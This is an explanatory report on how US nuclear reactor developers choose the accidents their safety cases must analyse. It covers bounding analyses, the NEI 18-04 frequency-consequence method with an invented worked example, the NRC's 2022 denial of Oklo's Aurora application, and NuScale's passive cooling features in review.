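Before a developer can show that a plant survives accidents, it has to choose which accidents and disturbances to analyse. These are the licensing basis events, and nearly every credit depends on them. Analysts take the source term from the worst of these events and use it to size the emergency zone. A piece of equipment has to meet the strictest quality standards only if it is needed in one of the events. If the list omits a serious accident, the conclusion can be wrong even when every later calculation is correct.

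Applicants for large water-cooled plants start from a list of accidents that the industry and its regulators have built up over decades, such as a broken coolant pipe or the loss of grid power. The list fits other designs poorly. A reactor that runs near atmospheric pressure cannot have a high-pressure pipe break, but one cooled by molten salt must cope with salt freezing in a pipe. Developers of new designs therefore need a method for choosing which accidents to consider. Some assume a release so large that the choice of accident hardly matters. Others estimate how often each accident would happen and judge it by its frequency and resulting dose together.

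### Assuming a release worse than any credible accident

In a bounding analysis, the developer assumes a release worse than any credible accident could cause and shows that the dose is still acceptable. Safety analyses for conventional plants already use a version of this method. The NRC's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for License Renewal of Nuclear Plants* explains that each plant's analysis includes an assumed accident in which all the radioactive krypton and xenon in the fuel escapes into the containment building.

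The calculation is short. For each radioactive substance, the analyst multiplies four numbers and then adds up the results:

dose = amount in the core × fraction that escapes × concentration at the boundary per unit released × dose per unit of concentration

The analyst picks a pessimistic value for each input. Suppose that releasing all the volatile material in the core of a hypothetical small reactor would give a person at the site boundary a dose of 60 rem. The developer would have to show that the barriers hold back about 60 per cent of that material to get the dose below the NRC's reference value of 25 rem, and more than 98 per cent to get it below 1 rem.

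None of the four numbers is a frequency, so the reviewer does not have to accept any estimate of how often valves stick or pumps fail. Kairos took this approach for Hermes. The drawback is that pessimistic assumptions multiply. A developer who doubles two of the numbers to be safe quadruples the calculated dose, and may then need a larger site or better barriers than the real hazard justifies.

Part 57 would accept two versions of this method, the maximum hypothetical accident and the maximum credible accident. To choose a maximum credible accident, but not a maximum hypothetical one, the developer lists possible accidents, removes those it considers unrealistic and takes the worst of the rest. The dose is usually lower than for a maximum hypothetical accident, but the result can be trusted only if the reasons for removing accidents are sound. If the developer wrongly removed a worse accident,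 or never thought of it, the maximum credible accident is not an upper bound.

### Sorting accidents by frequency

The main alternative is NEI 18-04, a method from the utility-led Licensing Modernization Project, which the Department of Energy helped fund. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade association, first issued it as *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019). Its stated aim was a process reproducible enough that "different knowledgeable parties would come to like conclusions". In June 2020 the NRC endorsed a revised version in *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (2020), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.233. The NRC accepted NEI 18-04 as one method for reactors not cooled by ordinary water, and applicants may use another if they can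 justify it.

The analysts group similar event sequences from a PRA into families and estimate how often each family would occur, which places it in one of three frequency bands. They also calculate the dose a person would receive over 30 days at the exclusion area boundary, the edge of the land the plant's owner controls.

| Band | Frequency per plant-year | Target dose |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence: likely in the life of one plant | 1 in 100 or more | 0.1 rem at once a year, rising to 1 rem at 1 in 10, then flat to 1 in 100 |
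| Design basis event: could happen somewhere in a fleet of plants | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 rem at 1 in 100, rising to 25 rem at 1 in 10,000 |
| Beyond-design-basis event: unlikely in the life of a whole fleet | 1 in 2 million to 1 in 10,000 | 25 rem at 1 in 10,000, rising to 750 rem at 1 in 2 million |

The right-hand column describes the frequency-consequence target, a line on a chart of frequency against dose. Both axes are logarithmic, and straight lines join the anchor points. The target dose in rem is therefore about (0.01/*f*)^0.70 for a design basis event with frequency *f* per year, and about 25 × (0.0001/*f*)^0.64 for a beyond-design-basis event.

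Three of the anchor doses come from existing rules and guidance. The NRC limits a member of the public to 0.1 rem a year from a plant's normal operation, the Environmental Protection Agency advises protective action such as evacuation at around 1 rem, and the NRC uses 25 rem as its reference value for design-basis accidents. Another anchor dose, 750 rem, would probably be fatal. Developers use the line to find out which events and equipment matter most, but the NRC cautioned that it does not show acceptance criteria or legal limits.

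The line is stricter on rare, severe accidents than on frequent, mild ones. At a frequency of once a year, frequency times dose is 0.1 rem per year. At 1 in 10,000 per year, it is 0.0025 rem per year, and at the bottom of the chart it is less than 0.0004. The line has this shape because people object more to one large accident than to many small ones with the same total harm.

A plant could keep each sequence below the line and still be dangerous if it had enough of them. NEI 18-04 therefore adds three limits on the total from all licensing basis events:

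- The plant must not exceed 0.1 rem at the site boundary more than once a year.
- The average person within 1 mile of the boundary must not have a yearly risk of early death above 5 in 10 million.
- The average person within 10 miles must not have a yearly risk of fatal cancer above 2 in a million.

Event frequencies are uncertain, so if the range between the 5th and 95th percentile estimates spans two bands, analysts assess the event in both. The NRC also told applicants not to treat 1 in 2 million as a hard cut-off. An event just below it may still need attention, for instance if a small change in conditions would make the plant behave much worse, which engineers call a cliff-edge effect.

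### An invented example

This example adds equipment to the small reactor from the bounding calculation. All the figures here are invented. The main cooling pump fails about once in 100 years, and when it does, the backup pump fails to start one time in ten. If both pumps fail, a passive heat exchanger takes over, and it fails once in 1,000 attempts. Separately, the system that cleans the reactor's gas leaks about once in 20 years, and a charcoal filter catches most of the radioactive material.

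| Invented sequence | Frequency per year | Dose | Band | Target dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Gas leaks and the filter works | 1 in 20 | 0.05 rem | Anticipated operational occurrence | 1 rem |
| B. Both pumps fail and the heat exchanger works | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 rem | Design basis event | 5 rem |
| C. Both pumps and the heat exchanger fail | 1 in 1 million | 40 rem | Beyond-design-basis event | About 480 rem |

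All three sequences are below the target. To classify the equipment, the designer asks what would happen without each item.

Without the heat exchanger, every double pump failure would lead to the 40-rem release. That would happen once in 1,000 years, and the target at that frequency is 5 rem. Removing heat is therefore a "required safety function", and the heat exchanger is the only equipment left to do it after the pumps fail. The designer classes it as safety-related, then reruns sequence B as a design-basis accident, with pessimistic assumptions and only safety-related equipment working, and checks that the dose stays below 25 rem.

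Suppose a gas leak is expected once in 20 years and would give a dose of 3 rem without the filter. This is above the 1-rem target for that frequency, so the filter matters to risk. But the leak is too frequent to be a design basis event, and 3 rem is far below the 25-rem reference value for accidents. The filter therefore goes into a middle class, "non-safety-related with special treatment", for which the developer sets reliability and performance requirements. Part 53 has a similar class.

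The backup pump is harder to classify. Without it, sequence C would happen once in 100,000 years, and the dose of 40 rem would still be below the target of about 110 rem, so the pump needs no special treatment based on frequency and dose alone. But under NEI 18-04, each event should have at least two independent features protecting against it, and a panel of the developer's own experts reviews whether the design depends too much on any one of them. The panel would probably put the pump in the middle class to maintain defence in depth.

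Analysts also identify risk-significant sequences, which deserve the most scrutiny. A sequence is risk-significant if it comes within 1 per cent of the target and its dose exceeds 0.0025 rem, about a tenth of what a person receives from natural background radiation in a month. Analysts should use the 95th-percentile estimates to check this. By the table's figures, A and C would qualify, but B would not.

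Now suppose the designer makes the core small enough for its decay heat to escape through the vessel wall into the ground. If everything else fails, some fuel is damaged, but the dose is only 0.5 rem. Even without the heat exchanger, a double pump failure would now be at a tenth of its target. The developer therefore earns a credit: the heat exchanger no longer has to be safety-related. In return, the developer must prove that the heat does escape that way.

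### When each method suits

Bounding works best for a reactor with little radioactive material or a distant site boundary. It also suits a developer whose components are too new to have reliability data. The invented reactor is a marginal case. Its release would give a dose of 60 rem, which is above the reference value, so the developer would have to add evidence about the barriers, reduce the power or buy more land.

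With NEI 18-04, the same developer could argue that the severe release is very rare and take credit for the equipment that makes it so. NuScale's method for sizing its emergency zone also accounts for how likely each accident sequence is. An applicant that uses all of NEI 18-04 does not have to meet the single-failure criterion. A developer that chooses its accidents another way must still apply that criterion to its conservative accident analyses or justify leaving it out.

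NEI 18-04 requires far more analysis in return. The PRA must eventually cover internal failures, external hazards such as earthquakes, accidents involving several reactors at one site, and radioactive material outside the core, such as in waste systems. When the NRC endorsed the method, it had not yet endorsed any standard for such a PRA of a non-water-cooled reactor, and NRC staff expected to decide how to review each PRA as it was submitted.

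The NRC accepted that a simpler design could have a less complex PRA, and that a developer might concentrate on showing with high confidence that the barriers would hold. But even this developer would need some PRA methods to find out what could damage the barriers and whether the failure of one would weaken another. Oklo had problems over this kind of information.

### Oklo's application

In March 2020, Oklo, a Californian company, applied for a combined licence to build and operate a reactor called Aurora at Idaho National Laboratory. It was the first such application for an advanced fission reactor that the NRC had accepted for review. Aurora was to be a very small fast reactor, which sustains its chain reaction with high-energy neutrons. It would have produced about 1.5 megawatts of electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application*. Heat pipes would have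 carried heat out of the core without a pump, using a fluid that evaporates at the hot end of a sealed tube and condenses at the cold end.

Oklo based its safety case for Aurora on a maximum credible accident. It proposed its own methods for deciding which accidents were credible, identifying the worst of them, and classifying equipment. It concluded that Aurora needed no safety-related equipment to control the reaction, remove heat or retain radioactive material. This is about the largest credit an applicant can request. It also makes the safety case depend almost entirely on the choice of accident, because there is no safety-related equipment to rely on if that choice is wrong.

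The NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022), the letter that ended the review, gives the fullest account of it. The staff found gaps in the application as soon as they received it. Normally they would have waited for the company to fill the gaps before accepting it, but they accepted it in June 2020 and devised a two-step review. Step 1 would take about five months and settle four basic matters: the maximum credible accident, the classification of equipment, the scope of the quality-assurance programme and which regulations applied. The full technical review would follow in step 2.

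At public meetings in August 2020, the staff presented example accident scenarios and the physical phenomena they needed more information about. Oklo responded with conceptual material that matched what was already in its application. The staff then sent formal questions, including one from an audit of how heat would move through the reactor, and examined Oklo's internal documents on how it had narrowed down its list of events. They still could not see how Oklo had arrived at its maximum credible accident, or why none of the equipment needed to be safety-related.

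By November 2020 the staff had resolved only the question of which regulations applied. They had made quality assurance part of the classification question, since its scope depends on classification. In December Oklo asked for a pause. In July 2021 it submitted two general reports, one on its method for choosing the maximum credible accident and one on its licensing method. The second also covered part of classification.

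The staff judged that these reports described concepts rather than methods that others could repeat, and that they left many questions for future applicants to answer. They listed five areas where the accident report needed more information and three where the other report did. One gap concerned the conditions for using the accident method. Oklo proposed requiring users to have an approved quality-assurance programme, but the staff replied that this did not seem specific enough. After three more meetings, Oklo submitted revised reports in October, and the staff found nothing substantively new in them.

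The NRC denied Oklo's application for the Aurora reactor on 6 January 2022. In *Citing 'Significant Information Gaps,' NRC Cans Oklo Advanced Reactor Project*, Weiss (2022) quoted Andrea Veil, the NRC's head of reactor regulation, who said the application had gaps in its information on Aurora's potential accidents and the classification of its safety systems. The denial was "without prejudice", so Oklo could reapply, and the NRC stressed that it had made no finding on whether the design was safe. Oklo told Power Magazine, in *NRC Dismisses Application for Oklo Advanced Nuclear Reactor* (2022), that it was "eager to continue moving forward" with the NRC, and not only on this project.

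The letter is not a neutral account, because an agency explaining a denial has reason to stress its own patience. In it, the NRC complained that Oklo had taken part in a trial of the method that became NEI 18-04 and then used a different one. In Oklo's favour, the NRC did not formally endorse NEI 18-04 until June 2020, three months after Oklo applied, and even then did not make it compulsory. Still, an applicant who invents a method has to explain it well enough for a reviewer to repeat it, and by the NRC's account Oklo had four chances to do so: the application, the answers to the formal questions, and two versions of the reports. Aurora may well have been as safe as Oklo claimed, but the review ended before the NRC could determine whether it was.

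### Oklo since the denial

Oklo has since made progress with both the NRC and the Department of Energy. In May 2026, it announced that the NRC had approved its report on Aurora's principal design criteria, the basic safety and performance requirements for the plant (Oklo, 2026). Oklo says the review took less than half the traditional time. The company can cite the approval in later applications. The approval settles what the plant must achieve, but Oklo still has to show which accidents the plant must survive.

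Oklo is building the first Aurora in Idaho under the Department of Energy's authority. The department approved the plant's Preliminary Documented Safety Analysis in June 2026 (World Nuclear News, *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor*, 2026). The review was part of the department's Reactor Pilot Program and covered hazards, accident scenarios and design controls (Asianet Newsable, *OKLO Stock Is Bouncing Back*). The plant's fuel factory had received a separate safety approval in December 2025 (Tomorrow's World Today, *Oklo's Advanced Nuclear Reactor "Aurora" Gets U.S. Design Approval*). In August 2026, the department also cleared another Oklo reactor, a test reactor at Lockhart in Texas, to load fuel and begin startup testing (Holloway, *DOE Authorisation Clears Oklo Groves Reactor for Fuel Loading and First Criticality*, 2026).

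The accident scenarios that the department approved cover a subject on which the NRC had found Oklo's application lacking. The department reviewed a new analysis, so its approval does not show that the old method was adequate. Oklo still wants NRC licences for later commercial plants, and the NRC's October 2026 rule on demonstration reactors lets an applicant reuse this kind of analysis. The NRC may therefore have to decide how far to accept a choice of accidents that another agency has already approved.

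### Events that nobody listed

Even with better documents, an accident that nobody lists would in effect have a frequency of zero in the PRA, a deeper problem that affects every new design. The accident would add nothing to the cumulative risk, and no equipment would become safety-related because of it. Even an experienced company working with a familiar technology can miss something, as Westinghouse did when it left the maintenance error out of its PRA for the AP1000.

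Operating experience is the best source of information about unexpected events, but a new design has none. Even extensive experience cannot establish how rare the rarest events are. If an event has not happened in *N* years of operation, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its frequency is below about 3/*N* per year. To show from experience alone that an event is rarer than 1 in 2 million per year, the industry would need 6 million plant-years without one, or 1,000 plants running for 6,000 years. Analysts instead estimate these frequencies by multiplying the frequencies of smaller failures that they can observe. This works for combinations of failures they know about, but it cannot account for a failure they have not imagined.

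One way to find accidents that might otherwise be missed is to go through the design component by component, asking how each could fail and what would follow. A developer can do this before it has a probabilistic risk assessment. The NRC has also drafted guidance on searching for initiating events that applies to any type of reactor. A systematic search finds many events that brainstorming would miss, and it gives the reviewer something to check. But the people doing it share the designer's understanding of how the plant works, so an error in that understanding can lead them all to miss the same event.

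Safety margins give more protection because they do not depend on what causes an accident. If the fuel can withstand temperatures several hundred degrees above those in the worst listed accident, it will also survive many unlisted accidents that overheat it. But a large temperature margin does little against other kinds of damage, such as corrosion from air or water that gets in, or a manufacturing fault that weakens every batch.

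NEI 18-04 includes defence in depth partly to compensate for "residual unknowns". A second barrier can stop an accident that nobody foresaw, but in practice the developer checks for two independent features in each listed event separately. Features that are independent in every listed event may still fail together in an unlisted one, such as a fire that spreads by a route nobody considered. The layers that help almost regardless of how an accident starts are a strong containment building, distance from populated areas and an evacuation plan. Developers of advanced reactors often ask to reduce or remove these layers.

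Bounding assumptions give the best protection against events the developer failed to list, provided the assumptions are truly bounding. If the developer assumes that all the radioactive material in the core escapes, no unlisted event can release more from the core. Most developers assume a smaller release because they want credit for at least one barrier, and they must then show that no event could break that barrier. A maximum credible accident gives the least protection, because the developer starts from a list of events, as in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), but without the frequencies and uncertainty ranges that would help a reviewer test the list.

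The objection therefore matters most where a credit depends on an accident being rare, and least where it depends on the release being small. If an unforeseen fault made the heat exchanger in the invented example fail once in 10 attempts instead of once in 1,000, Sequence C would happen once in 10,000 years, and its 40 rem would exceed the 25-rem target. In the version with the smaller core, the dose is 0.5 rem, which would exceed the target only if the accident happened more than once every five years. A reviewer of that version could worry much less about overlooking failures of the pumps and the heat exchanger, and spend the time checking whether heat flows through the vessel wall as calculated, which the developer can test.

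## How NuScale's passive features fared in review

Conduction through a vessel wall is one of the simplest passive features. Most passive systems also depend on valves, weakly driven flow and whatever is dissolved in the water. NuScale Power, a US company, has taken a small water-cooled reactor with such systems through two NRC reviews. It applied for certification of its first design at the end of 2016, and the NRC's rule certifying the design, *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), took effect on 21 February 2023. The NRC sent the company its approval of a more powerful version, *Standard Design Approval for the NuScale Power Company, LLC US460 Power Plant* (Sampson, 2025), on 29 May 2025.

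### How a module cools itself

Each NuScale reactor, or module, is a steel vessel that holds the core, the pressurizer and two steam generators. Because the steam generators are inside the vessel, there are no large coolant pipes to break. A steel containment vessel fits closely around the reactor vessel, and both stand mostly under water in a large pool. The first design allowed up to 12 modules in one building, each producing 160 megawatts of heat and about 50 megawatts of electricity.

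No pump moves the reactor's water. The core heats it, and it rises through a central chimney called the riser. Near the top it passes over the steam generator tubes, gives up heat and becomes denser. It then sinks back to the core through the downcomer, the ring-shaped space between the riser and the vessel wall. The pressure driving this loop is small:

driving pressure = density difference × gravity × height

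With a density difference of 50 kilograms per cubic metre over a height of 10 metres (round figures, not NuScale's), the driving pressure is about 5 kilopascals, a twentieth of atmospheric pressure. The loop partly corrects itself, because when the flow slows, the water spends longer in the core, gets hotter and lighter, and rises more strongly. In a simple model of such a loop, doubling the resistance cuts the flow by only about a fifth.

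If the plant cannot send steam to the turbine, the decay heat removal system takes over. It has two independent loops, each connecting one steam generator to a heat exchanger in the pool. Water boils in the steam generator, the steam condenses in the heat exchanger, and the condensate flows back. One loop is enough for most accidents that do not involve a coolant leak.

The module has emergency core cooling valves in case of a leak or the failure of both loops. Vent valves let steam out of the reactor vessel into the containment vessel. The steam condenses on the containment's inner wall, which the pool keeps cool, and the water collects at the bottom. Recirculation valves then let that water back into the reactor. The first design had three vent valves and two recirculation valves, and needed one of each to open. The valves open on a signal from the protection system or when electric power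 fails.

### What the NRC accepted in 2020

The biggest credit NuScale received was for needing neither alternating nor direct current to cope with its design-basis events. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2020), in *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor*, NuScale's would be the first plant licensed without Class 1E (safety-grade) power. The earlier AP1000 had no safety-grade AC supply but still had safety-grade batteries.

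NuScale needed exemptions from all or part of eight general design criteria to get this credit. Criteria 17 and 18 cover electric power systems and their inspection. The other six each contain a provision on electric power: criterion 33 (replacing lost coolant), 34 (removing residual heat), 35 (emergency core cooling), 38 (removing heat from the containment), 41 (cleaning the containment atmosphere) and 44 (cooling water). The staff recommended granting all the exemptions because NuScale had met the conditions of an earlier NRC-approved report on when a passive plant can do without safety-grade power.

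The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation* for the US460 classes the battery system as not safety-related but as performing a function important to safety. Battery power holds the vent valves shut in normal operation, so losing it would start emergency cooling in a module that did not need it. Although the batteries do not have to meet the Class 1E rules, NuScale assumes in its risk model that they are as reliable as a Class 1E system, and the plant's owner must control their reliability and availability to keep that assumption true.

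The committee also accepted NuScale's own source terms, subject to the staff's conditions, in place of those the NRC uses for large plants. It concluded that NuScale could build and operate the plant without undue risk to the public. But it said that, because of omissions and uncertainties, nobody could yet validate the very low risk figures in NuScale's PRA.

### Valves that must open, and one that must close

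Failures of the emergency cooling valves were among the most important contributors to risk in NuScale's PRA. The valves are an unusual hydraulic type. Having five protects against separate random faults, but years in hot, radioactive water containing boric acid could leave deposits in all five and make them fail together. NuScale modified the valves after its first demonstration tests, and they passed further tests. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards still wanted long-term qualification tests that included fouling and deposits, and asked to review the results.

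The valves must also stay shut when the reactor is at full pressure. If a stray signal or power fault opened them then, the reactor would discharge its coolant violently into the containment. NuScale therefore added an inadvertent actuation block valve, which closes when the pressure difference between reactor and containment is high, keeping the main valve shut, and reopens as the difference falls.

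The NRC staff and NuScale argued for two years about whether the single-failure criterion, which covers active components, applied to this block valve. NuScale defined an active component as one that changes position to perform its safety function. It treated check valves as active, in line with NRC policy from the 1990s, but did not apply the criterion to the block valve. In *Transient and Accident Analyses* (2019), a preliminary evaluation, the NRC staff objected that the block valve was a first-of-a-kind part, more complex than a check valve and without the same operating experience.

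In December 2018 NuScale took the question to the Commission in a letter, which the NRC filed as a request for clarification about "active-passive components". NuScale argued that the valve's closing function was either passive or a kind of active function that the single-failure criterion did not cover. Doane (2019), in *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to NuScale Power LLC's Inadvertent Actuation*, then put the staff's question to the Commission. The staff warned that NuScale might have to reanalyse most of its accidents if the Commission decided against it. On 2 July 2019 (the date given in the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2019 Commission Papers*), the Commission told the staff to review the design without assuming that the valve fails to close.

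The block valve fits the IAEA's passive category C, so NuScale had a reasonable case for calling it passive. But the staff's objection was about reliability, which the classification does not establish. Tests resolved part of that objection. The opposite fault, in which the block valve sticks shut and stops emergency cooling, proved tolerable because a spring still opened the main valve once the pressures in the two vessels equalised, and NuScale's evaluations showed no core damage.

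### Water without boron

Operators of pressurised-water reactors dissolve boron in the coolant to absorb neutrons and help control the reaction. When the coolant boils, the boron stays behind, and the steam condenses into nearly pure water. When a NuScale module cools itself by boiling and condensing water, boron therefore builds up in the core while water with little boron collects in the downcomer. If something pushed this water into the core, the reaction could restart quickly and damage the fuel.

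The problem emerged late in the process, during the committee's review of how boron moves around the module. NuScale changed some of the protection system's settings and the design, including adding holes in the riser that let water from the core side mix with water in the downcomer. NuScale used pessimistic calculations to show that enough boron would remain in the downcomer during events until the emergency cooling valves open, and the staff confirmed this for 72 hours.

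Once the emergency valves open, though, the water level drops below the holes, which then stop working. In some accidents, including small leaks, the boron in the downcomer would fall below the safe level within a few hours. The module would remain stable if left undisturbed, but it would be in danger if operators trying to recover the plant, for example by adding water, moved the diluted water into the core. They would have no instrument to show where the boron was.

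The staff judged that these boron events would not damage the core and that NuScale did not need to add them to its PRA. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards partly disagreed. It called the missing events the most important omission in the risk analysis, and asked that the first company applying to build a plant work out a recovery strategy and update the PRA. NuScale's PRA had identified two human actions as important to risk, injecting water into the reactor and flooding the containment. Both reduce risk in the accidents NuScale modelled, but the committee noted that they might also matter in the boron accidents NuScale had left out. Independent reviewers looking across several chapters of the application caught the omission.

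### A reactor that restarts when it cools

The reaction could also restart without any diluted water. The negative temperature coefficient slows the reaction when the core overheats, but it also makes the reaction easier to sustain as the core cools. A passive system that cools the core very well for a day or two therefore reduces the margin that keeps the reactor shut down.

For the first NuScale design to return to power this way, several conditions had to coincide:

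- The most effective control rod fails to go in and stays out for at least 24 to 48 hours.
- The fuel is near the end of its cycle, when the coolant contains little boron.
- The core has become cold, for instance through emergency cooling.
- Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, has had 24 to 36 hours to decay.

General Design Criterion 27 requires the control rods and emergency boron together to control the reaction reliably in an accident, with an allowance for stuck rods. NuScale could not show that the reactor would stay shut down under all these conditions, so it asked for an exemption. It argued that the core would return to at most 2 per cent of full power, or about 3 megawatts of heat, and that the fuel would stay well within its limits. It also argued that operators would have a day or more to free the stuck rod, add boron or flood the containment with borated water.

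The staff and most of the committee agreed. Some members thought NuScale should have strengthened the safety-grade equipment instead of relying on an exemption. All of them considered a restart after shutdown undesirable and said that the exemption should not become a precedent. Their reluctance makes sense even though the calculated risk was negligible, because the NRC was accepting a low consequence in place of one of the three basic safety functions, shutting the reactor down and keeping it shut down. In 2018, the staff had also asked whether NuScale should add the event to its list of design-basis events, since it could happen within 72 hours of an ordinary disturbance.

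### Unstable flow in the steam generator

In a conventional pressurised-water reactor, the reactor coolant flows inside the steam generator tubes and the water outside them boils. NuScale reversed this, so water enters the bottom of each coiled tube, boils on the way up and leaves as steam. If the flow into a tube rises slightly, more of the tube fills with water instead of steam. That change in density travels up the tube and alters the resistance a moment later, which can drive the flow back the other way. Engineers call this cycle density wave oscillation.

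The oscillations do not threaten the fuel. NRC staff assumed that the flow in the tubes was unstable and found that the reactor's own flow remained stable. But repeated swings in temperature and pressure could wear out the tubes early, and the tubes separate radioactive coolant from the steam system. The steam generators are also half of the decay heat removal system, so tube failures in both generators would disable the system's two loops and leave the module dependent on the emergency valves.

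NuScale proposed to resolve the steam generator issue later, through tests and a task for the first company to apply for a plant licence. Some committee members thought NuScale should have finished the work before receiving a certification. The majority accepted the delay because the staff proposed to exclude the steam generator from what the certification would settle.

The staff proposed, and the committee supported, three such exclusions: the structural strength and leak-tightness of the steam generator tubes, the design of a shield wall, and leakage from the combustible gas monitoring system. After a severe accident, the monitoring system would have drawn gas out of the containment through fairly wide pipes that were not safety-grade. The committee feared that this could spread contamination and even let hydrogen explode outside the containment. An exclusion lets the rest of a design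 go forward, but any company that wants to build the plant has to reopen the excluded question, at its own expense and with a less certain outcome.

### What changed in the US460

The US460 has up to six modules and raises the power of each from 160 to 250 megawatts of heat, enough to generate about 77 megawatts of electricity. More power means more decay heat, so NuScale had less margin for the unresolved problems. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025) describes how the company dealt with them.

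To keep enough boron in the water returning to the core, NuScale put holes in the riser at several heights and added baskets of boron inside the containment, which dissolves into that water when the emergency valves open. With this stronger design, which some committee members had wanted in 2020, NuScale no longer needed the exemption from criterion 27. The calculated margin to a restart was still small, but NuScale pointed to conservative assumptions in its model, and the staff's own fluid simulations showed enough mixing. The committee accepted the result but recommended that NuScale quantify the effect of those assumptions and that operators demonstrate the margin again for each new load of fuel.

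The baskets only help if the emergency valves open, so NuScale added a timer that opens them eight hours after a shutdown in which the decay heat removal system is running. After every reactor trip, operators check whether the reactor will stay shut down without the extra boron and whether gas conditions in the coolant are acceptable. If they confirm both, they can bypass the timer. If they do nothing, the valves open, which is safe but inconvenient. To test how much operator error affects risk, NuScale set every human-error probability in the PRA to its 95th-percentile value, and the NRC staff reviewed the results. The core-damage frequency rose by a factor of 2.8 and the large-release frequency by a factor of 6.4, but both still met the Commission's goals.

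NuScale also completed its tests of the emergency valves, and the committee no longer had concerns about whether they would open on demand. NuScale replaced the gas-monitoring arrangement with a passive recombiner, a catalyst that turns hydrogen and oxygen back into water. New flow restrictors on two coolant lines slow the loss of water if a line breaks outside the containment. In the PRA, core damage was slightly more frequent than for the first design, but large releases were much rarer.

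NuScale fitted a restrictor at the inlet of each tube to steady the flow, though this did not eliminate the instability. It also limited how long a module may operate in conditions where oscillation could occur. Operators compare the temperature of the hot reactor coolant with that of the steam. Time counts towards the limit when the comparison indicates a reduced margin, or when the module is too cool for the comparison to be valid. Operators also inspect the tubes, whose walls are 1.27 millimetres thick, including a 0.25 millimetre allowance for wear over the plant's life.

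The NRC staff accepted the temperature limit although they could not confirm the computer model behind it. In NuScale's calculations, a module always reached the limit before oscillations began. Correspondence published by the NRC shows that the staff had earlier told NuScale its report on the model would not be complete enough to review without measurements from tests in 2022. But those tests covered only part of the range of conditions that NuScale had analysed, and the test rig differed from the real steam generator in a way that the data did not seem to account for. The staff eventually decided that the uncertainty was reasonable given the low risk from a tube failure, but refused to approve the model for general use. NuScale thus received approval for a restriction on operation where it could not prove that the passive feature would always work as intended.

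### What passive cooling removed and what it added

NuScale's passive systems eliminated or reduced several accidents that dominate the analysis of conventional plants, but most of the disputed problems came from the features that replaced conventional equipment.

| What the design removed | What does the job instead | The problem this created |
|---|---|---|
| Large coolant pipes | Steam generators inside the reactor vessel, with water boiling in coiled tubes | Unstable flow that can wear the tubes |
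| Pumps that inject borated water | The module's own water, boiling and condensing | Nearly boron-free water in the downcomer |
| Safety-grade power for emergency cooling | Valves that open when power fails | A power fault alone can start emergency cooling |
| Early operator action | Unattended cooling for 72 hours | A core cold enough for the reaction to restart |

In the second and fourth rows, every component works as designed, so an analyst who checked only how each part could break would find neither problem. Finding them requires tracking the water, boron and temperature through the whole module over days. Westinghouse did this kind of interaction study for the AP1000 using a matrix of systems, and a design with fewer parts still needs one.

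Redundancy can also depend on the accident. Emergency cooling in the US460 normally needs one of two vent valves and one of two recirculation valves. But if a coolant line breaks outside the containment and operators cannot isolate it, so much water escapes that the module needs all four valves and at least one decay-heat loop. If any valve stays shut, operators must add water to prevent core damage. Reviewers should therefore check whether a system said to have a spare valve would still have one in the worst accident on the list.

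### How many tests make a valve reliable

A PRA needs a probability that each valve fails when called on. The direct way to estimate it is to operate the valve many times and count the failures. If the probability of failure is *p* each time, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

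(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 95 per cent upper bound on a valve's failure probability is calculated the same way as for an accident that has never happened, with trials in place of years. A valve that works 3,000 times without failing probably has a failure probability below about 1 in 1,000, and supporting 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so the developer then needs roughly 4,700 trials to support 1 in 1,000.

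The rule holds only if every trial resembles a real demand. Operating a new valve three thousand times in clean water gives little evidence of how a valve will perform after sitting shut for two years in hot boric acid, so the committee asked for tests that included fouling. Ageing each valve before each trial would take far too long, so developers combine a modest number of realistic tests with analysis.

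Redundancy reduces the chance of failure much less when a single cause can disable both valves. If two valves each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If 5 per cent of failures come from something that affects both, such as deposits or a manufacturing fault, they fail together about once in 20,000 demands, 50 times as often. Demonstrating even that rate by testing pairs of valves would take about 60,000 trials without a joint failure, so estimates of shared failures nearly always rely on data from other equipment.

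NuScale estimated the failure rates of its emergency valves by breaking each valve into parts and combining general industry data, operating experience with similar parts and information about its own design. The NRC staff said confidence in the numbers was limited because no such valve had ever been in service. The uncertainty matters because incomplete opening of these valves featured in about 90 per cent of the core damage scenarios for the US460 at power. The staff accepted the PRA after reviewing sensitivity studies in which the results still met the Commission's goals with different failure rates. The first company that applies to build the plant must confirm the data.

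This is consistent with the committee's view that the valve question was resolved. The committee was satisfied that the valves open when they should, while the staff were discussing how often they might fail to open, which takes far more evidence to estimate.

### When natural circulation itself falls short

A passive system can also fail even when every valve is in the right position. The flow may be too weak because a valve passes less water than expected, or because gas that does not condense has collected in a heat exchanger. Engineers call this functional failure and estimate its probability by comparing the cooling the system delivers with the cooling the core needs, both of which are uncertain.

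A hypothetical system delivers on average 30 per cent more cooling than the core needs, with a normally distributed uncertainty. It falls short about once in 740 demands if the standard deviation is 10 per cent of the need, but about once in 44 if the standard deviation is 15 per cent. For a system with modest margins, most of the safety case therefore depends on how well the developer knows the uncertainty, and a weak driving force makes it harder to know.

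In practice the analyst works through a computer model of the plant. NuScale's method for the first design went roughly as follows:

1. Define failure. For emergency cooling, this meant fuel cladding above about 1,200°C with the core uncovered for a sustained period. For the decay heat removal system, it meant enough pressure to break the reactor vessel.
2. Select the accidents in which the passive system has to work and which contribute at least 1 per cent of the core-damage frequency.
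3. Give each important uncertain quantity, such as valve flow, water level or trapped gas, a range and a probability distribution.
4. Simulate the accidents with different combinations of these values and estimate how often the system fails.

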